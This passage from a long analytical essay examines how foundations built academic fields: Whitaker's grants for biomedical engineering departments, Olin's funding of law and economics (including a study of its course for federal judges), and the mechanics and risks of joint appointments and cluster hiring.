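Other large grants went mainly to construction. The University of Virginia received $3 million for its programme and $7.5 million towards a building, according to Newswise (1998). At Michigan, The University Record reported $2 million for degree programmes and $8 million for a new building and renovations. Sharing laboratories gives engineers and biologists a practical reason to stay in one unit, and a dean would find it awkward to break up a department that had just moved into its own building. UW–Madison won one of the smaller awards, which were worth up to $1 million, as it set up new degrees.

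### Which departments Whitaker paid for

Published totals for the foundation's awards differ slightly. One is $805 million, of which more than $710 million went to biomedical engineering, while the Chronicle of Philanthropy gives $825 million. The difference equals the $20 million awarded for research abroad, which may be included in only one of the totals. Close to 1,500 faculty members received research grants and more than 400 graduate students received fellowships, which agrees with Bloom's "nearly 2000 students and faculty". The grants also helped pay for 13 buildings.

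The number of departments is easy to confuse with the number of programmes, and many degrees never go through accreditation, in which ABET, an outside body, inspects engineering courses.

| | Around 1990 | 2000s | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programmes granting degrees at any level | about 50 | over 100 (2003) | – |
| Departments | 22 | nearly 75 (2006) | about 80 |
| Accredited bachelor's programmes | 20 | 75 (2009) | 118 (2020) |

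The Chronicle of Philanthropy credits Whitaker with spurring the development of 30 departments. About 53 opened between the early 1990s and 2006, so at least 23 of them were not among the 30. The number may be higher, since Whitaker also supported existing departments, such as Boston's. Katona thought Whitaker's grants also encouraged universities that received nothing to start departments. That is plausible, because engineering schools compete for the same students, but universities would have copied a popular subject no matter who had paid for the first departments.

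The new biomedical engineering department at Washington University in St. Louis grew quickly. WashU's *Uncas A. Whitaker Hall dedicated* (2002) reports that the six-year-old department had 10 full-time faculty, more than 270 undergraduates and nearly 70 graduate students. With 27 undergraduates for every professor, the chair could ask for more faculty positions based on teaching needs alone.

Some departments were older than the Whitaker Foundation. Duke Biomedical Engineering's *Our History* says NIH funding helped prompt its undergraduate programme in 1967. The department followed in 1971, with five faculty, and ABET accredited its degree the next year. Federal money had started the field in universities, and Whitaker revived its growth after fifteen slow years, so Philanthropy Roundtable's claim that Whitaker "essentially invented" biomedical engineering as a freestanding discipline is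 too strong.

### What would have happened without the money

Shu Chien, a professor of bioengineering at UC San Diego, told the Chronicle of Philanthropy that the field would still have developed without Whitaker but would have needed another 20 years to get where it was in 2006. Chien knew the field thoroughly, but he also directed an institute at San Diego that bore Whitaker's name, so he had reason to give Whitaker generous credit.

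A rough calculation gives a similar answer. If 23 departments opened without direct help in about 15 years, universities were founding about 1.5 a year unaided, and at that rate the other 30 would have taken another 20 years. But this assumes that none of the 23 were copying Whitaker's grantees and that none of the 30 would have opened without a grant. The first assumption understates the foundation's importance and the second overstates it, so the agreement with Chien's figure is partly luck.

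Katona himself gave the foundation a smaller part in the boom. In his foreword he puts advances in biology first, because a better understanding of genes and cells gave engineers new things to model and build. He puts student interest second and then mentions the growing medical industry, which had begun to hire biomedical engineers. He says only that Whitaker "accelerated the process". A foundation president usually has good reason to claim more, but Katona was also reassuring colleagues that they would manage without him. The slides *BME education after Whitaker* answer "NO!!" to the question of whether the field depended on the foundation.

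Student demand was strong. Linsenmeier and Saterbak (2020), in *Fifty Years of Biomedical Engineering Undergraduate Education*, note that universities started even the early undergraduate programmes partly to take advantage of it, at a time when industry offered few jobs. Demand alone does not explain why universities created departments, since they could have offered the degree with faculty borrowed from other departments, as most did in cognitive science. Linsenmeier and Saterbak point out that a department could control its own resources and curriculum. William Brody, then president of Johns Hopkins University, remembered that most universities were unwilling to start one or could not afford to. Matching grants addressed both problems, which suggests that Whitaker had more influence on the form the field took than on how many students wanted to study it.

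The timing is consistent with this. The number of programmes grew slowly while Whitaker mainly made research grants, and quickly once it paid universities to build. ABET accredited four new bachelor's programmes in the 1990s and 51 between 2000 and 2009. Because a programme must produce a graduate before ABET will inspect it, most of those 51 probably began between the mid-1990s and 2005, when Whitaker was spending most. However, the advances in biology came in the same years. The best test would compare universities that narrowly won a Whitaker grant with those that narrowly missed one, but there may have been few near misses. By Katona's account, the foundation could fund virtually every highly rated proposal in the boom years.

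### A federal institute for the field

The other possible cause of the growth is the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB), which Congress created within NIH in December 2000. It came too late to explain departments that opened in the 1990s, and it was partly a result of Whitaker's money.

Radiologists and engineers both campaigned for the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering. Radiologists had wanted their own home at NIH since the mid-1970s. In 1995 they founded the Academy of Radiology Research, whose sole purpose was to lobby for one, according to Physics Today's *New NIH institute seeks to serve physicists and engineers in medicine*. The engineers were represented on public policy by the American Institute for Medical and Biological Engineering (AIMBE), formed in 1991 with financial help from Whitaker. Hendee, Chien and colleagues,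 three of whom took part in the campaign, describe it in *The National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering* (2002). Bills for an imaging institute failed in 1996 and 1997. The engineers declined to support a separate proposal for a bioengineering centre because it would have had no funding authority. The two groups then jointly backed a bill covering both subjects, and the radiologists' academy organised a grassroots campaign for it.

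NIH had not planned to add an institute. Chien recalls that it instead offered a small coordinating office with a budget of about $2 million, no power to make grants and a planned life of ten years. The campaigners wanted something permanent. Whitaker helped give the engineers an organisation that could negotiate with the radiologists and speak to Congress, a good example of policy proximity. But the radiologists were the larger force and might eventually have won an imaging institute by themselves.

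In 2004, NIBIB paid for only about 15% of NIH's grants in imaging and bioengineering, and the older institutes paid for the rest. NIH had also changed its application form to let researchers propose to "create a novel design" or develop a technology instead of testing a hypothesis. That change may have mattered as much to young engineers as the creation of NIBIB.

### Degrees and jobs since 2006

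Biomedical engineering easily passes the degree test. The number of accredited bachelor's programmes kept rising after the foundation closed, from 75 at the end of 2009 to 92 at the start of 2015 and 118 in 2020, when Linsenmeier and Saterbak thought it was levelling off. Data USA's *Biomedical Engineering* counts 13,914 degrees at all levels in 2024, slightly fewer than the year before.

It is harder to tell whether Whitaker trained too many people. In 2006, some researchers were already worried that it had produced more graduates than could find jobs. Katona admitted that he sometimes worried too, and *BME education after Whitaker* has "(good?)" beside its prediction that the growth of programmes would slow. The foundation's staff pointed to a federal forecast that jobs in the field would grow by 31% through 2012.

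Growth on that scale is no longer expected. In *Bioengineers and Biomedical Engineers*, the Bureau of Labor Statistics counts 22,200 jobs in 2024 and projects 5% growth by 2034, with about 1,300 openings a year. Universities award more than ten degrees for every opening. That ratio exaggerates the problem, because one person can earn several degrees and many graduates never look for a job with that title. In a survey of 1,352 graduates from 2006–07, 41% went into industry, 35% to graduate school and 16% to medical school. Those who work as biomedical engineers earn a median of $106,950, almost exactly the median for all engineers. People who worried that the occupation would stay small were right, but the degree also leads to other careers.

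### Who pays now

Young researchers had the most to lose when Whitaker closed, because its grants had paid for work that was too preliminary for NIH. Coulter took over part of Whitaker's role but focused mainly on turning discoveries into products. AIMBE credits Coulter with nearly two decades of support. Most of the field's money now comes from the federal government, so it passes the third test but depends on Congress for funding every year.

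In May 2025 the Trump administration proposed reducing NIH's 27 institutes and centres to eight. The American College of Radiology reported that the plan would have moved the National Institute of Biomedical Imaging and Bioengineering (NIBIB) into a new National Institute of General Medical Sciences, and the research spending table from NCSES, the federal science statistics agency, shows no separate 2026 request for NIBIB. Research!America's *NIH Institutes and Centers Funding Levels* (January 2026) still lists the institute, at $440.6 million. That is the same amount as in 2025 and 2023, so inflation has reduced the budget's value over three years. Supporters of a separate institute at least have a budget line to defend, which they lacked when bioengineering grants were scattered across NIH.

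Universities seem to have taken over the salaries. From 2001 to the mid-2010s, the number of tenured and tenure-track professors of biomedical engineering rose by about 67 a year in a nearly straight line, with no obvious break when the foundation closed. Undergraduate numbers rose by about 1,600 a year over much the same period, or 24 for each new professor, so teaching gave universities a reason to keep hiring. Universities don't cover every salary in full, since professors with posts in medical schools often raise part of theirs from grants. Established departments can also attract new donors. In 2025 an alumnus gave $20 million to endow the biomedical engineering department that North Carolina State University shares with the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. According to NC State's *Accelerating Momentum*, the gift should make it easier to add faculty positions, among other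 things.

It is too early to know how the field will do on the fourth test, because most of the professors hired in the Whitaker years probably have not retired yet. Duke's department has already outlasted the likely retirement of its five founders. When a post falls vacant, biomedical engineers will discuss whom to hire, an advantage that a cognitive scientist in a psychology department lacks. But their dean will also consider enrolment. At Georgia Tech, one of the largest producers of biomedical engineering graduates, bachelor's degrees in the subject fell from 307 to 273 in 2025–26 (Georgia Tech, 2026).

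## New approaches that took posts in existing departments

A new approach can spread without a department of its own if existing departments hire people who use it. Law and economics, which uses economic reasoning to predict and judge the effects of legal rules, spread through American law schools in this way. The John M. Olin Foundation began funding it in the 1970s and became by far its largest funder. The Whitaker Foundation spent about $710 million on biomedical engineering, much of it to get universities to build new departments. Olin spent about a tenth as much, though legal research doesn't need laboratories. Behavioural economics and cognitive neuroscience spread in a similar way on smaller budgets.

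A law school appoints and tenures its own professors, so it works much like a department. Before it hires someone who does economics, its professors have to believe that economics is useful to lawyers, and they need a candidate who can also teach contracts or torts. It helps if schools they envy have already made such an appointment. A funder can retrain established professors, who then vote on whom to hire. It can also pay young scholars to gain the qualifications law schools already ask for, and place programmes at leading schools, hoping that others will copy them.

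### Manne's committee and his summer school

Economists first got into law schools partly by accident. Aaron Director wanted a post in the University of Chicago's economics department in the 1940s but had no doctorate. The law school's only economist, Henry Simons, had recently died, and the school gave Director his place. According to Open Philanthropy, the economist Friedrich Hayek arranged for the Volker Fund, a philanthropic foundation, to pay for the appointment. When Director retired, the law school replaced him with another economist, Ronald Coase. It had therefore refilled the same post twice before law and economics had really become a field.

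Until the late 1960s, almost all serious work in law and economics was done at Chicago. Henry Manne, a law professor who had studied there, wanted to spread it, and in 1965 he persuaded the national associations of law schools and of economists to set up a joint committee. According to *Henry Manne's Struggle to Institutionalize Law and Economics* (Gindis and Medema, 2025), the committee attracted eminent people, but one of them, the economist George Stigler, doubted that it could overcome what he called "indifference or slight mutual hostility" between the professions. It completed only one project, a 1969 discussion at Stanford in which two economists and two law professors considered an economist's critique of the law on defective products. One member of each pair was enthusiastic about using economics in law and the other was pessimistic. Manne moved on to other work, nobody funded a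 second meeting, and the associations let the committee lapse in 1975.

Manne concluded that law professors would have to learn economics before they could see its use. He also wanted an organisation that he controlled, with regular funding. In 1971 he brought 25 law professors to the University of Rochester for three and a half weeks of microeconomics. He gave each of them $1,000, expenses and, as he recalled, "some very fancy meals" (quoted in Parloff, 2008, *Law and economics 2.0*).

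The teachers were well-known economists who, in the early years, did not try to apply economics to law. The law professors had to do that themselves, using a textbook by Richard Posner that applied economics to nearly every area of law. A professor of property law could then write about property in a new way that his colleagues could still recognise as legal scholarship. Because he already had a post, the field gained a member without a university having to create a new position.

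Manne (1993), describing his own achievement, reports that close to 600 law professors had taken the course and that every major American law school had at least one professor trained in the relevant economics. A few weeks of price theory doesn't make someone a specialist, but a hiring committee needs only one or two members who can explain why an unusual candidate is good.

In *Henry Manne, Pareto in the Pines*, Gindis and Medema (2026) agree that the summer school drove the field's spread, but they don't think it could have succeeded just anywhere. Many law schools already wanted more social science in their teaching, and the obvious rival, the law and society movement, drew on sociology and had failed to gain much of a foothold. Manne offered training to professors who were already looking for something like it, an approach likely to succeed under Frickel and Gross's theory.

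### Candidates that law schools could recognise

In 1974 Manne founded the Law and Economics Center at the University of Miami. Olin gave it $100,000 that year, according to Philanthropy Roundtable's *Linking Law and Economics*. The center's Olin fellowships paid for economics students to take a law degree. Of the 33 fellows, 16 got academic posts, mostly in law schools. A graduate with both qualifications could teach ordinary law courses, so a law school could hire one without deciding whether it wanted an economist.

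Economists who taught in law schools still usually had both a law degree and a doctorate. According to Leiter Reports (2011), a blog by the legal philosopher Brian Leiter, 25% of law professors with doctorates in economics had no law degree, compared with 16% of those with doctorates in other subjects. Law schools had thus become somewhat more willing to waive the law degree for economists. Leiter also advised aspiring academics against taking Vanderbilt University's doctorate in "Law and Economics". Hiring committees presumably find it easier to judge a doctorate from an economics department than one in a combined subject.

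### Programmes at the leading schools

Olin began funding programmes at elite law schools in the early 1980s, inspired by Manne's centre in Miami. Open Philanthropy's account of this draws on a history by the political scientist Steven Teles. Once Chicago, Yale and Harvard had programmes, other schools felt they had to "keep up with the Joneses". Between 1986 and 1989, programmes followed at Penn, Stanford, Berkeley, Virginia, Columbia, Duke, Georgetown and Toronto. Olin paid for these too, so it is hard to tell how much the later schools were imitating their rivals and how much they were attracted by the funding.

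From 1985 to 1989, Olin and other conservative foundations gave at least $4.45 million to build up the field, or more than $9 million in 2017 dollars. Nine million dollars would employ seven professors for about five years at the illustrative $250,000 a year per post used earlier. This was not enough to pay for the professors at eleven law schools, and the foundations mostly did not try to fund them.

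By the time of Olin's last gift, Stanford's programme, which Olin funded, had made 369 research grants to faculty and students and invited 135 outside scholars to its seminar, according to Stanford Law School's *Law and Economics Program Receives $3 Million Gift*. The programme's graduates had taken academic posts at more than a dozen universities. The law school itself appointed the professors. Sloan had also paid for seminars in cognitive science, but a law professor who attended Stanford's could publish the resulting work in law reviews and have it count towards promotion.

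Olin spent more on law and economics than on any other project, according to National Review (2005). Philanthropy Roundtable, which is sympathetic to Olin's aims, puts the total at more than $68 million in one account. Another of its accounts, *Olin Brings Law and Economics to Campus*, reports about $50 million for work within law schools and $20 million for individual research and special programmes.

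### Two weeks of economics for federal judges

In 1976 Manne started a similar course for federal judges, who hold office for life and whose rulings bind later courts. The Center paid for a beachside hotel and invited the judges' families. The two-week course covered supply and demand, property rights, monopoly, regulation and some statistics. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including the future Supreme Court justices Ruth Bader Ginsburg and Clarence Thomas.

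A lawyer who expects to appear before a judge trained in economics has a reason to learn some, and law schools have a reason to teach it. The course was therefore an unusually direct link between the field and policy, even though judges don't appoint professors. We don't know how much it increased hiring, but *Ideas Have Consequences* (Ash, Chen and Naidu 2026) provides much clearer evidence of its effect on the judges.

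Judges who chose to attend probably differed from those who never did, so the main comparison is only among judges who attended at some point. It sets the change in a judge's decisions after the course against the change, on the same court over the same years, among colleagues who had gone earlier or would go later. From 1977 until the late 1980s the course had more applicants than places and admitted them in order of application, so the year in which a judge attended was partly a matter of luck. Courts also assign cases more or less at random, which makes it unlikely that trained judges simply received different cases. In simplified form, the model is:

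decision = judge's usual tendency + tendency of that court in that year + *γ* × attended + everything else

"Attended" is 0 before the course and 1 afterwards, so *γ* is the estimated effect of attending. The data included about 200,000 appeal decisions from 1970 to 2005 and about a million criminal sentences from 1992 onwards. Ash and colleagues measured economic language with software that learns which words appear in similar contexts. They scored each opinion by how close its words were to terms such as "externalities" and "transaction costs".

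| Outcome | Estimated change after the course | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Economic language in appeal opinions | About 0.3 standard deviations in the short run, 0.5 before 1987 | Fades in the long run |
| Votes against labour and environmental agencies | Up 16–17 percentage points | Judges' votes may already have been shifting before they attended |
| Conservative votes in labour and regulation cases | Up 5 to 30 percentage points, depending on the method | Experts had coded only about 5% of cases |
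| Prison sentences for convicted defendants | Up about 6 percentage points | Earlier trends could explain part of the change |

The result for votes against agencies is the most striking, but it also needs the most caution. In some versions of the analysis, judges' voting was already changing in the three years before they attended, so some may have signed up because they were becoming more sceptical of regulation. In several other versions the early change disappears and the effect remains, but Ash and colleagues say they cannot fully rule out that growing scepticism led judges to attend.

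Prison sentences increased by about 8 percentage points for crimes that did not involve drugs. For drug crimes the increase was about 4 points and not statistically distinguishable from zero. This difference makes the course a more believable cause, because Milton Friedman, who taught on it, usually began by arguing that recreational drugs should be legalised. The judges also picked up economic concepts without using any more statistical language, which is roughly what one would expect from two weeks of teaching.

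Ash and colleagues estimate that the course could account for 10% of the rise in conservative voting by appeal judges between the mid-1970s and the early 2000s. They multiply their lowest estimate of the effect, 0.05, by the 40% of judges who attended, which gives 0.02, a tenth of the total rise of 0.2. They assume that the effect lasts, which their main comparison cannot establish because the comparison judges eventually took the course too. They also leave out any influence that trained judges had on their colleagues through precedent.

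### After Olin closed

The Olin Foundation spent down its endowment and made large final gifts before it closed in 2005. Harvard Law School (2003) announced a gift of $10 million, the largest foundation grant in the school's history, and expected other donors to match it. Stanford received $3 million, bringing its total since 1987 to $8.2 million. If the schools invested these gifts and spent 4.5% a year, Harvard would have about $450,000 annually before any matching money, and Stanford $135,000. These amounts would be enough to continue fellowships and seminars but not to support a faculty, which the schools were already paying for.

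The programmes outlasted the foundation. Stanford Law School's *John M. Olin Program in Law and Economics* now reports more than 200 visiting speakers, up from 135 at the time of the final gift. The original judges' course ended in 1998, though the Center continued to run shorter, more specialised ones. Manne's course for law professors still exists. The agenda for the Law & Economics Center's *Economics Institute for Law Professors* (2025) covers a fortnight at a hotel in Park City, Utah.

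In 2008 Robert Litan of the Kauffman Foundation told Parloff that law and economics had lost its momentum and its funding. Litan had an incentive to describe the field as exhausted, because he was about to announce $10 million to revive it and turn it towards entrepreneurship. The loss of Olin funding probably did hurt conferences and student fellowships. It threatened professors less, because law schools paid their salaries and their research often needed little more than time and data. Chilton, Macey and Versteeg (2026) write in *Contemporary Law and Economics* that the field has continued to grow and become more technically sophisticated.

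### Economists who were willing to be influenced

Behavioural economics studies how people actually make choices, including the predictable mistakes that standard economic theory leaves out. Herbert Simon had criticised economists' assumptions about rationality since the 1950s without changing what most of them did. In the early 1980s Eric Wanner, who later ran a programme to fund the field, asked the psychologist Daniel Kahneman how a foundation could help. In a recollection published by the Russell Sage Foundation, Kahneman says he replied that it wasn't possible to "spend a lot of money honestly" on the project. He also thought it futile to fund psychologists who wanted to influence economics, and recommended supporting "economists who were willing to be influenced".

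His reasoning fits how departments hire. An economics department asks economists to assess its candidates, and a psychologist's praise is unlikely to persuade them. Kahneman says Russell Sage's first grant in the area let the economist Richard Thaler spend 1983–84 with him in Vancouver. Thaler later became a professor at Chicago's business school and won the Nobel prize in economics.

The Sloan and Russell Sage foundations launched a joint programme in behavioural economics in 1986. It spent modestly and kept supporting the same few economists, whose ideas were unpopular. This was probably more useful to them than a large one-off grant would have been. Russell Sage still funds research in the field, a two-week summer institute, and small grants for doctoral students and recent graduates. The institute resembles Manne's summer school, but its students are early in their careers and still choosing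 what to work on. Behavioural economists now hold posts mainly in economics departments and business schools.

### A centre that followed its director

Cognitive neuroscience studies how the brain produces mental processes such as memory and attention. Michael Gazzaniga made a start with a small Sloan grant, and the James S. McDonnell Foundation and the Pew Charitable Trusts then provided $12 million for the field's first big programme. More than a dozen universities competed for centre grants of $1.2 million over three years. The foundations made eight awards in December 1989, though Pennisi had reported that there would be six. If each award was for $1.2 million, the centres took $9.6 million, or four-fifths of the money. One award went jointly to UC San Diego, the Scripps Clinic and the Salk Institute. The Los Angeles Times' *La Jolla Institutions to Create Brain Research Center* reported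 that it would support eight graduate students and four postdoctoral fellows.

The smaller grants were meant to encourage researchers to work across subjects. Dupont's *New Funding For Cognitive Neuroscience* explains that researchers could apply for $30,000 a year for two years, with preference for work that needed at least two branches of the field. Other grants let people who had just finished a doctorate train for a year in a subject new to them. A neurobiologist who learned to run psychological experiments could then apply for jobs in neurobiology or psychology departments.

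Dartmouth College received one of the centre grants while Gazzaniga worked there. When he moved to the University of California, Davis, he started a centre there, and the James S. McDonnell Foundation's grant records list $480,000 for it in 1993. Manne's Law and Economics Center also moved, leaving Miami for Emory University in 1980 and becoming part of George Mason University's law school in 1986, when Manne became dean. A university may lose such a centre when its director leaves for a better job. This matters less for the field if other departments have hired the people the centre trained.

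Most cognitive neuroscientists now work in psychology and neuroscience departments. Dartmouth and Johns Hopkins, which both won centre grants, each have a department of "psychological and brain sciences". The grants may have encouraged such changes, but brain scanning was becoming common in psychology anyway, and departments wanted people who could do it.

### Wealthy backers or easy problems

Law and economics may have spread because its conclusions suited rich people. In his case studies for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser suspected that big business and wealthy individuals had promoted neoliberalism, the broader revival of free-market ideas, because they stood to gain from it. If the same was true of law and economics, a field whose ideas benefit no such group could copy its methods and achieve much less.

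The history of the judges' course gives the suspicion some support. To fund it, Manne wrote to eleven major corporations, stressing what the course might mean for antitrust law, which restrains monopolies. All eleven sent $10,000. Early law and economics scholars generally favoured weaker antitrust enforcement. Manne also invited liberal economists to teach, but George Priest, a regular instructor, recalled that they mostly covered uncontroversial topics such as supply and demand.

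Corporate money can explain the judges' beachside hotel better than it explains why young law professors staked their careers on law and economics. Untenured professors need to publish quickly, and probably few other subjects offered such important problems that were so easy to solve. Douglas Baird, later dean of Chicago's law school, remembered the early years as "just like knocking over Coke bottles with a baseball bat". Posner would spend six weeks studying family law and then publish articles arguing that everyone in the field was wrong. Baird got tenure for his work on bankruptcy, which he summed up as pointing out that a dollar today is worth more than a dollar tomorrow.

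In the same period, conservative donors also put millions of dollars into regional law firms meant to fight for conservative causes in court, but these achieved little. Wealthy backing was evidently not enough by itself. It may not always be necessary either, since behavioural economics had no obvious business constituency when it began and still won over many economists with small grants. The money probably made law and economics spread faster and further, particularly among judges, but it worked as well as it did because scholars could build careers on the ideas.

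### Who chooses the questions

Founders who place their people in other departments give up much of their control over what those people study. Law schools hired professors to work on law and promoted them for work that impressed other law professors and economists. The schools had no obligation to follow Manne's agenda. In 2008 Litan complained that the field had become "incredibly mathematical, very niche, highly theoretical". It has since become much more empirical and paid more attention to behavioural findings. Ash and colleagues think a judges' course based on recent scholarship would be quite different from Manne's.

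Chilton and colleagues call law and economics a less cohesive movement than it used to be. They define it as the use of social science to study law in a way that is "typically" informed by economics, which would include much work that Manne might not have recognised as law and economics. They also defend it against a newer movement, law and political economy, whose members argue that nobody can separate the economy from politics. This outcome might satisfy a founder who cares mainly about good research, but it could disappoint one who wanted scholars to keep working on a particular problem, even if universities refilled every post.

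Manne kept much closer control at George Mason, where as dean he required new professors to have some background in economics. Two of the roughly ten professors he inherited took doctorates in economics at the school's expense while teaching half the usual load. All first-year students had to take a course in quantitative methods. The school had no separate course in law and economics, because nearly every course already included it. Manne admitted that this approach made the school intellectually narrow, and he could use it at only one of the country's nearly 200 law schools.

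## How joint appointments work and where they break

A joint appointment is a compromise between founding a new department and keeping every post in the existing ones. The existing department pays only part of a professor's salary, and the new field gets part of that professor's time without needing the power to grant tenure. This can work well, but it is most likely to fail when the professor leaves or the money runs out, and many years may pass before anyone notices that the agreement didn't cover that.

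### From the proposal to the tenure vote

A centre that wants a professor has to find a department that wants the same person. According to Inside Higher Ed, deans and heads of department may dislike sharing what they regard as theirs. A department with a vacancy expects a full-time colleague, but under a joint appointment it gets only half of the person's time. It will be more receptive if the centre pays half the salary for a post the department would not otherwise have had, and a foundation can supply that money.

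Under Columbia University's *Joint and Interdisciplinary Appointments*, whoever is planning a search consults the other dean before starting it. The two sides then sign an agreement on how they will split the salary, office space and income from grant overheads, and on the professor's duties to each. They can change the agreement only if everyone consents. Columbia reserves the name "joint appointment" for posts shared between departments, or with a professional school that acts as one. It has a separate category for posts shared with centres and institutes, because only departments can nominate someone for tenure.

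The shares can be unequal. In one of Columbia's examples, a cancer centre pays 80% of the salary of a professor in the Department of Medicine. In another, the home school pays the salary while an institute provides space and research funds.

Even a post split equally between two units at Columbia has a single administrative home, which prepares the tenure case and handles pay and leave. The candidate still has to go through both units' tenure processes. New York University's *Assistant Professor of Economics and Data Science*, an advertisement for a post starting in 2025, offers similar terms. Teaching and service are split evenly between the economics department and the Center for Data Science. The tenure home is economics, but both units take part in the evaluation.

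The two units that share a professor may value different work. Widely used software could impress data scientists but count for little with economists who expect articles in economics journals. The professor also has to attend both units' meetings, so two half-time appointments can easily take more time than one full-time job.

The University of Washington dealt with both problems in writing. Its provost permanently pays half the salary of a number of professors who combine data science with another subject. Each has a detailed agreement, and they generally devote half their teaching to data science courses of interest beyond their home department and half their service to data science across the campus. The university's data science centre, the eScience Institute, oversees that half of their duties. An institute representative contributes to their annual reviews and promotion cases, and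 argues for giving credit to newer kinds of work. Moore-Sloan Data Science Environments' *Creating Institutional Change in Data Science*, which Washington and two other universities wrote in about 2017, lists such appointments in seven fields, from astronomy to sociology.

### When the money stops or the holder leaves

Suppose a philosophy department and a bioethics centre share a philosopher, whose post again costs an illustrative $250,000 a year. A foundation pays the centre's half for five years, a total of $625,000. The philosopher gets tenure in philosophy, spends half her time on bioethics, and leaves for another university after twelve years.

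If the university takes over the centre's half in year six, the two possible agreements have the same effect until the philosopher leaves. Under the first, the whole position returns to her tenure home, the philosophy department, which hires a Kant scholar. Under the second, the centre may refill its half, so the two units look for another philosopher who works on medical ethics. The table compares the results over thirty years, ignoring any gap between holders. It also includes the case where the university never takes over the centre's half and the philosopher returns to philosophy full time.

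| What happens | Full-time years of bioethics | Foundation's cost for each |
|---|---|---|
| University does not take over the centre's half | 2.5 | $250,000 |
| University takes over, and the line returns to philosophy | 6 | about $104,000 |
| University takes over, and the centre may refill its half | 15 | about $42,000 |

Endowing half a post permanently would take about $2.8 million at a 4.5% payout, more than four times what the foundation spent. A promise from the university to refill the post is therefore worth a great deal, but it doesn't come due until year twelve, when the foundation may have closed.

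The philosophy department has a fair case for wanting the post back, because once it has given the philosopher tenure, it may have to find the other half of the salary, $125,000 a year, if the university doesn't. The foundation can reduce that risk by getting the provost to promise the money before anyone is hired, which also weakens the department's claim to the whole post.

Joseph Fins, who headed the medical ethics division at Weill Cornell Medical College, described how a field can lose its share of a joint appointment even when the professor stays at the university. In *Bioethics programs called to address "new normal" under health care reform* (2013), he explained that a professor's home post is usually safe because the institution would have to eliminate the whole department to cut it. The secondary role in bioethics has no such protection, and very few people had tenure in bioethics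 itself. Administrators looking for savings "might keep the faculty but take them out of the bioethics program".

Fins was speaking from experience and gave no count of programmes that had lost people this way. Ruth Fischbach, who directed Columbia's bioethics centre, shared his worry about budgets but said some programmes were expanding. His point about tenure, however, follows from the appointment rules, and it reveals a gap in the second agreement above. The refilling clause applies only when the post is vacant, so it does not help the centre if the philosopher stays but the dean moves her back to teaching logic.

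Boston University, by contrast, appointed the twelve professors it hired with its Whitaker award to the biomedical engineering department. Their secondary appointments were in eight other departments, including ophthalmology, according to BU Today. If the ophthalmologists lost interest, biomedical engineering would still have the professor and a claim on the faculty position. This design is much safer for a new field, but the field must already have a department, which most cognitive science programmes did not.

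### What crossing disciplines does to a career

A tenure home offers little protection to someone who never gets tenure. In a study later published as *Prominent but Less Productive*, Leahey, Beckman and Stanko (2015) examined 32,000 articles by almost 900 scientists based in research centres. Interdisciplinary work increased the scientists' citations but reduced the number of papers they produced. Leahey's summary of the findings, *Interdisciplinary research may lead to increased visibility but also depresses scholarly productivity* (2017), attributes most of the loss to the early stages of a project, when researchers have to learn unfamiliar concepts and techniques and work out how to talk to one another. Peer review was less of an obstacle than the team had expected.

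Assistant professors in interdisciplinary fields have about six years to build a record. This is awkward because their papers come more slowly from the start, and citations take years to accumulate.

The largest study, *Slow convergence* (Berkes, Marion and colleagues, 2024), followed 154,021 people who earned doctorates in biomedical fields between 1970 and 2013. It scored each paper by the share of its references that lay outside its main discipline, and grouped researchers by the median score of the papers they wrote around the time of their dissertations. It treated a career as over when someone published nothing for five years. Half of the most interdisciplinary 1% had stopped publishing by year eight, while the groups between the 10th and 75th percentiles took more than 20 years to lose half their members.

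Among papers by the same author, those with 60% of their references outside their discipline were about 5 percentage points less likely to be in the least-cited quarter than those with 20%. Much of this difference arose because papers with no outside references were especially likely to be in that quarter.

The least interdisciplinary quarter of researchers also stopped publishing earlier than those in the middle, so it would be too simple to conclude that interdisciplinary work ends careers. Someone who stops publishing may have failed to get tenure, or may have taken a good job in a company or hospital. Still, Berkes and colleagues point out that eight years is close to when a researcher who has done a postdoc would come up for tenure, and most of the people who left did so early.

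Among researchers whose careers lasted, those who started out more interdisciplinary than average tended to become less so, particularly in the first few years, while those who started out narrower tended to broaden. Most of the growth in interdisciplinary biomedical research came from this second group. This lends some support to Henry Manne's method in law and economics of retraining professors who already had posts.

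Evidence on hiring and tenure is thinner. Zheng, Peng and colleagues (2025) traced more than 30,000 tenure-track faculty and reached the conclusion in their title, *Interdisciplinary PhDs face barriers to top university placement within their disciplines*. Their study leaves out people who never got a tenure-track post. In economics, *How Interdisciplinary Research Affects Tenure Decision at Elite Economics Departments* used the CVs of 553 tenure-track faculty at 50 leading universities between 2000 and 2024. It matched interdisciplinary researchers with similar faculty who did no interdisciplinary work and found no significant effect on who got tenure, though a sample of that size could miss a modest penalty.

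Aoki-Sherwood and Larremore, who study hiring between disciplines, note that findings on interdisciplinary researchers' early careers vary by field, career stage, university prestige and the definition of interdisciplinary work. Most of the results would make sense if departments are wary of hiring people who cross disciplines but judge them much like anyone else once hired. If so, a centre does better to look for a department that wants the candidate than to offer half the salary to persuade a reluctant one. None of these studies compares people in joint posts with people in ordinary ones, so they don't show whether a joint post raises or lowers the career risk of interdisciplinary work.

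### Hiring several people at once

Someone in a joint post may be the only person in the department who works on the new subject. Cluster hiring is meant to help with this by appointing several people, usually in different departments, to work on one theme, such as ageing or water. It is expensive. Universities' programmes cost from $1.5 million to $36 million in a study reported by Inside Higher Ed.

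The main finding of Bloom, Curran and Brint's *Interdisciplinary Cluster Hiring Initiatives in U.S. Research Universities* was that cluster hiring had not been particularly successful in getting scholars to work across disciplines. They surveyed 199 people hired in clusters at 20 universities. According to UC Riverside (2020), the team had identified 84 research universities that used the method, and also interviewed 18 administrators and examined publications. The limited collaboration is perhaps to be expected if each new professor joins a different department and needs that department's approval for tenure.

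A field could still gain posts from a cluster whose members rarely work together. It is harder to say whether the field keeps those posts, because most of the universities in the earlier study had begun cluster hiring within the previous eight years and had not yet developed measures such as tenure rates. The University of Wisconsin–Madison had paid for its clusters entirely from three outside sources and was moving the cost, in stages, to its own schools and colleges. Foundations hope for the same transfer when they pay for the first years of a post. But a school that takes on the cost has good reason to ask, when a cluster member leaves, whether it still wants a replacement on the same theme.

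### The Moore-Sloan data science centres

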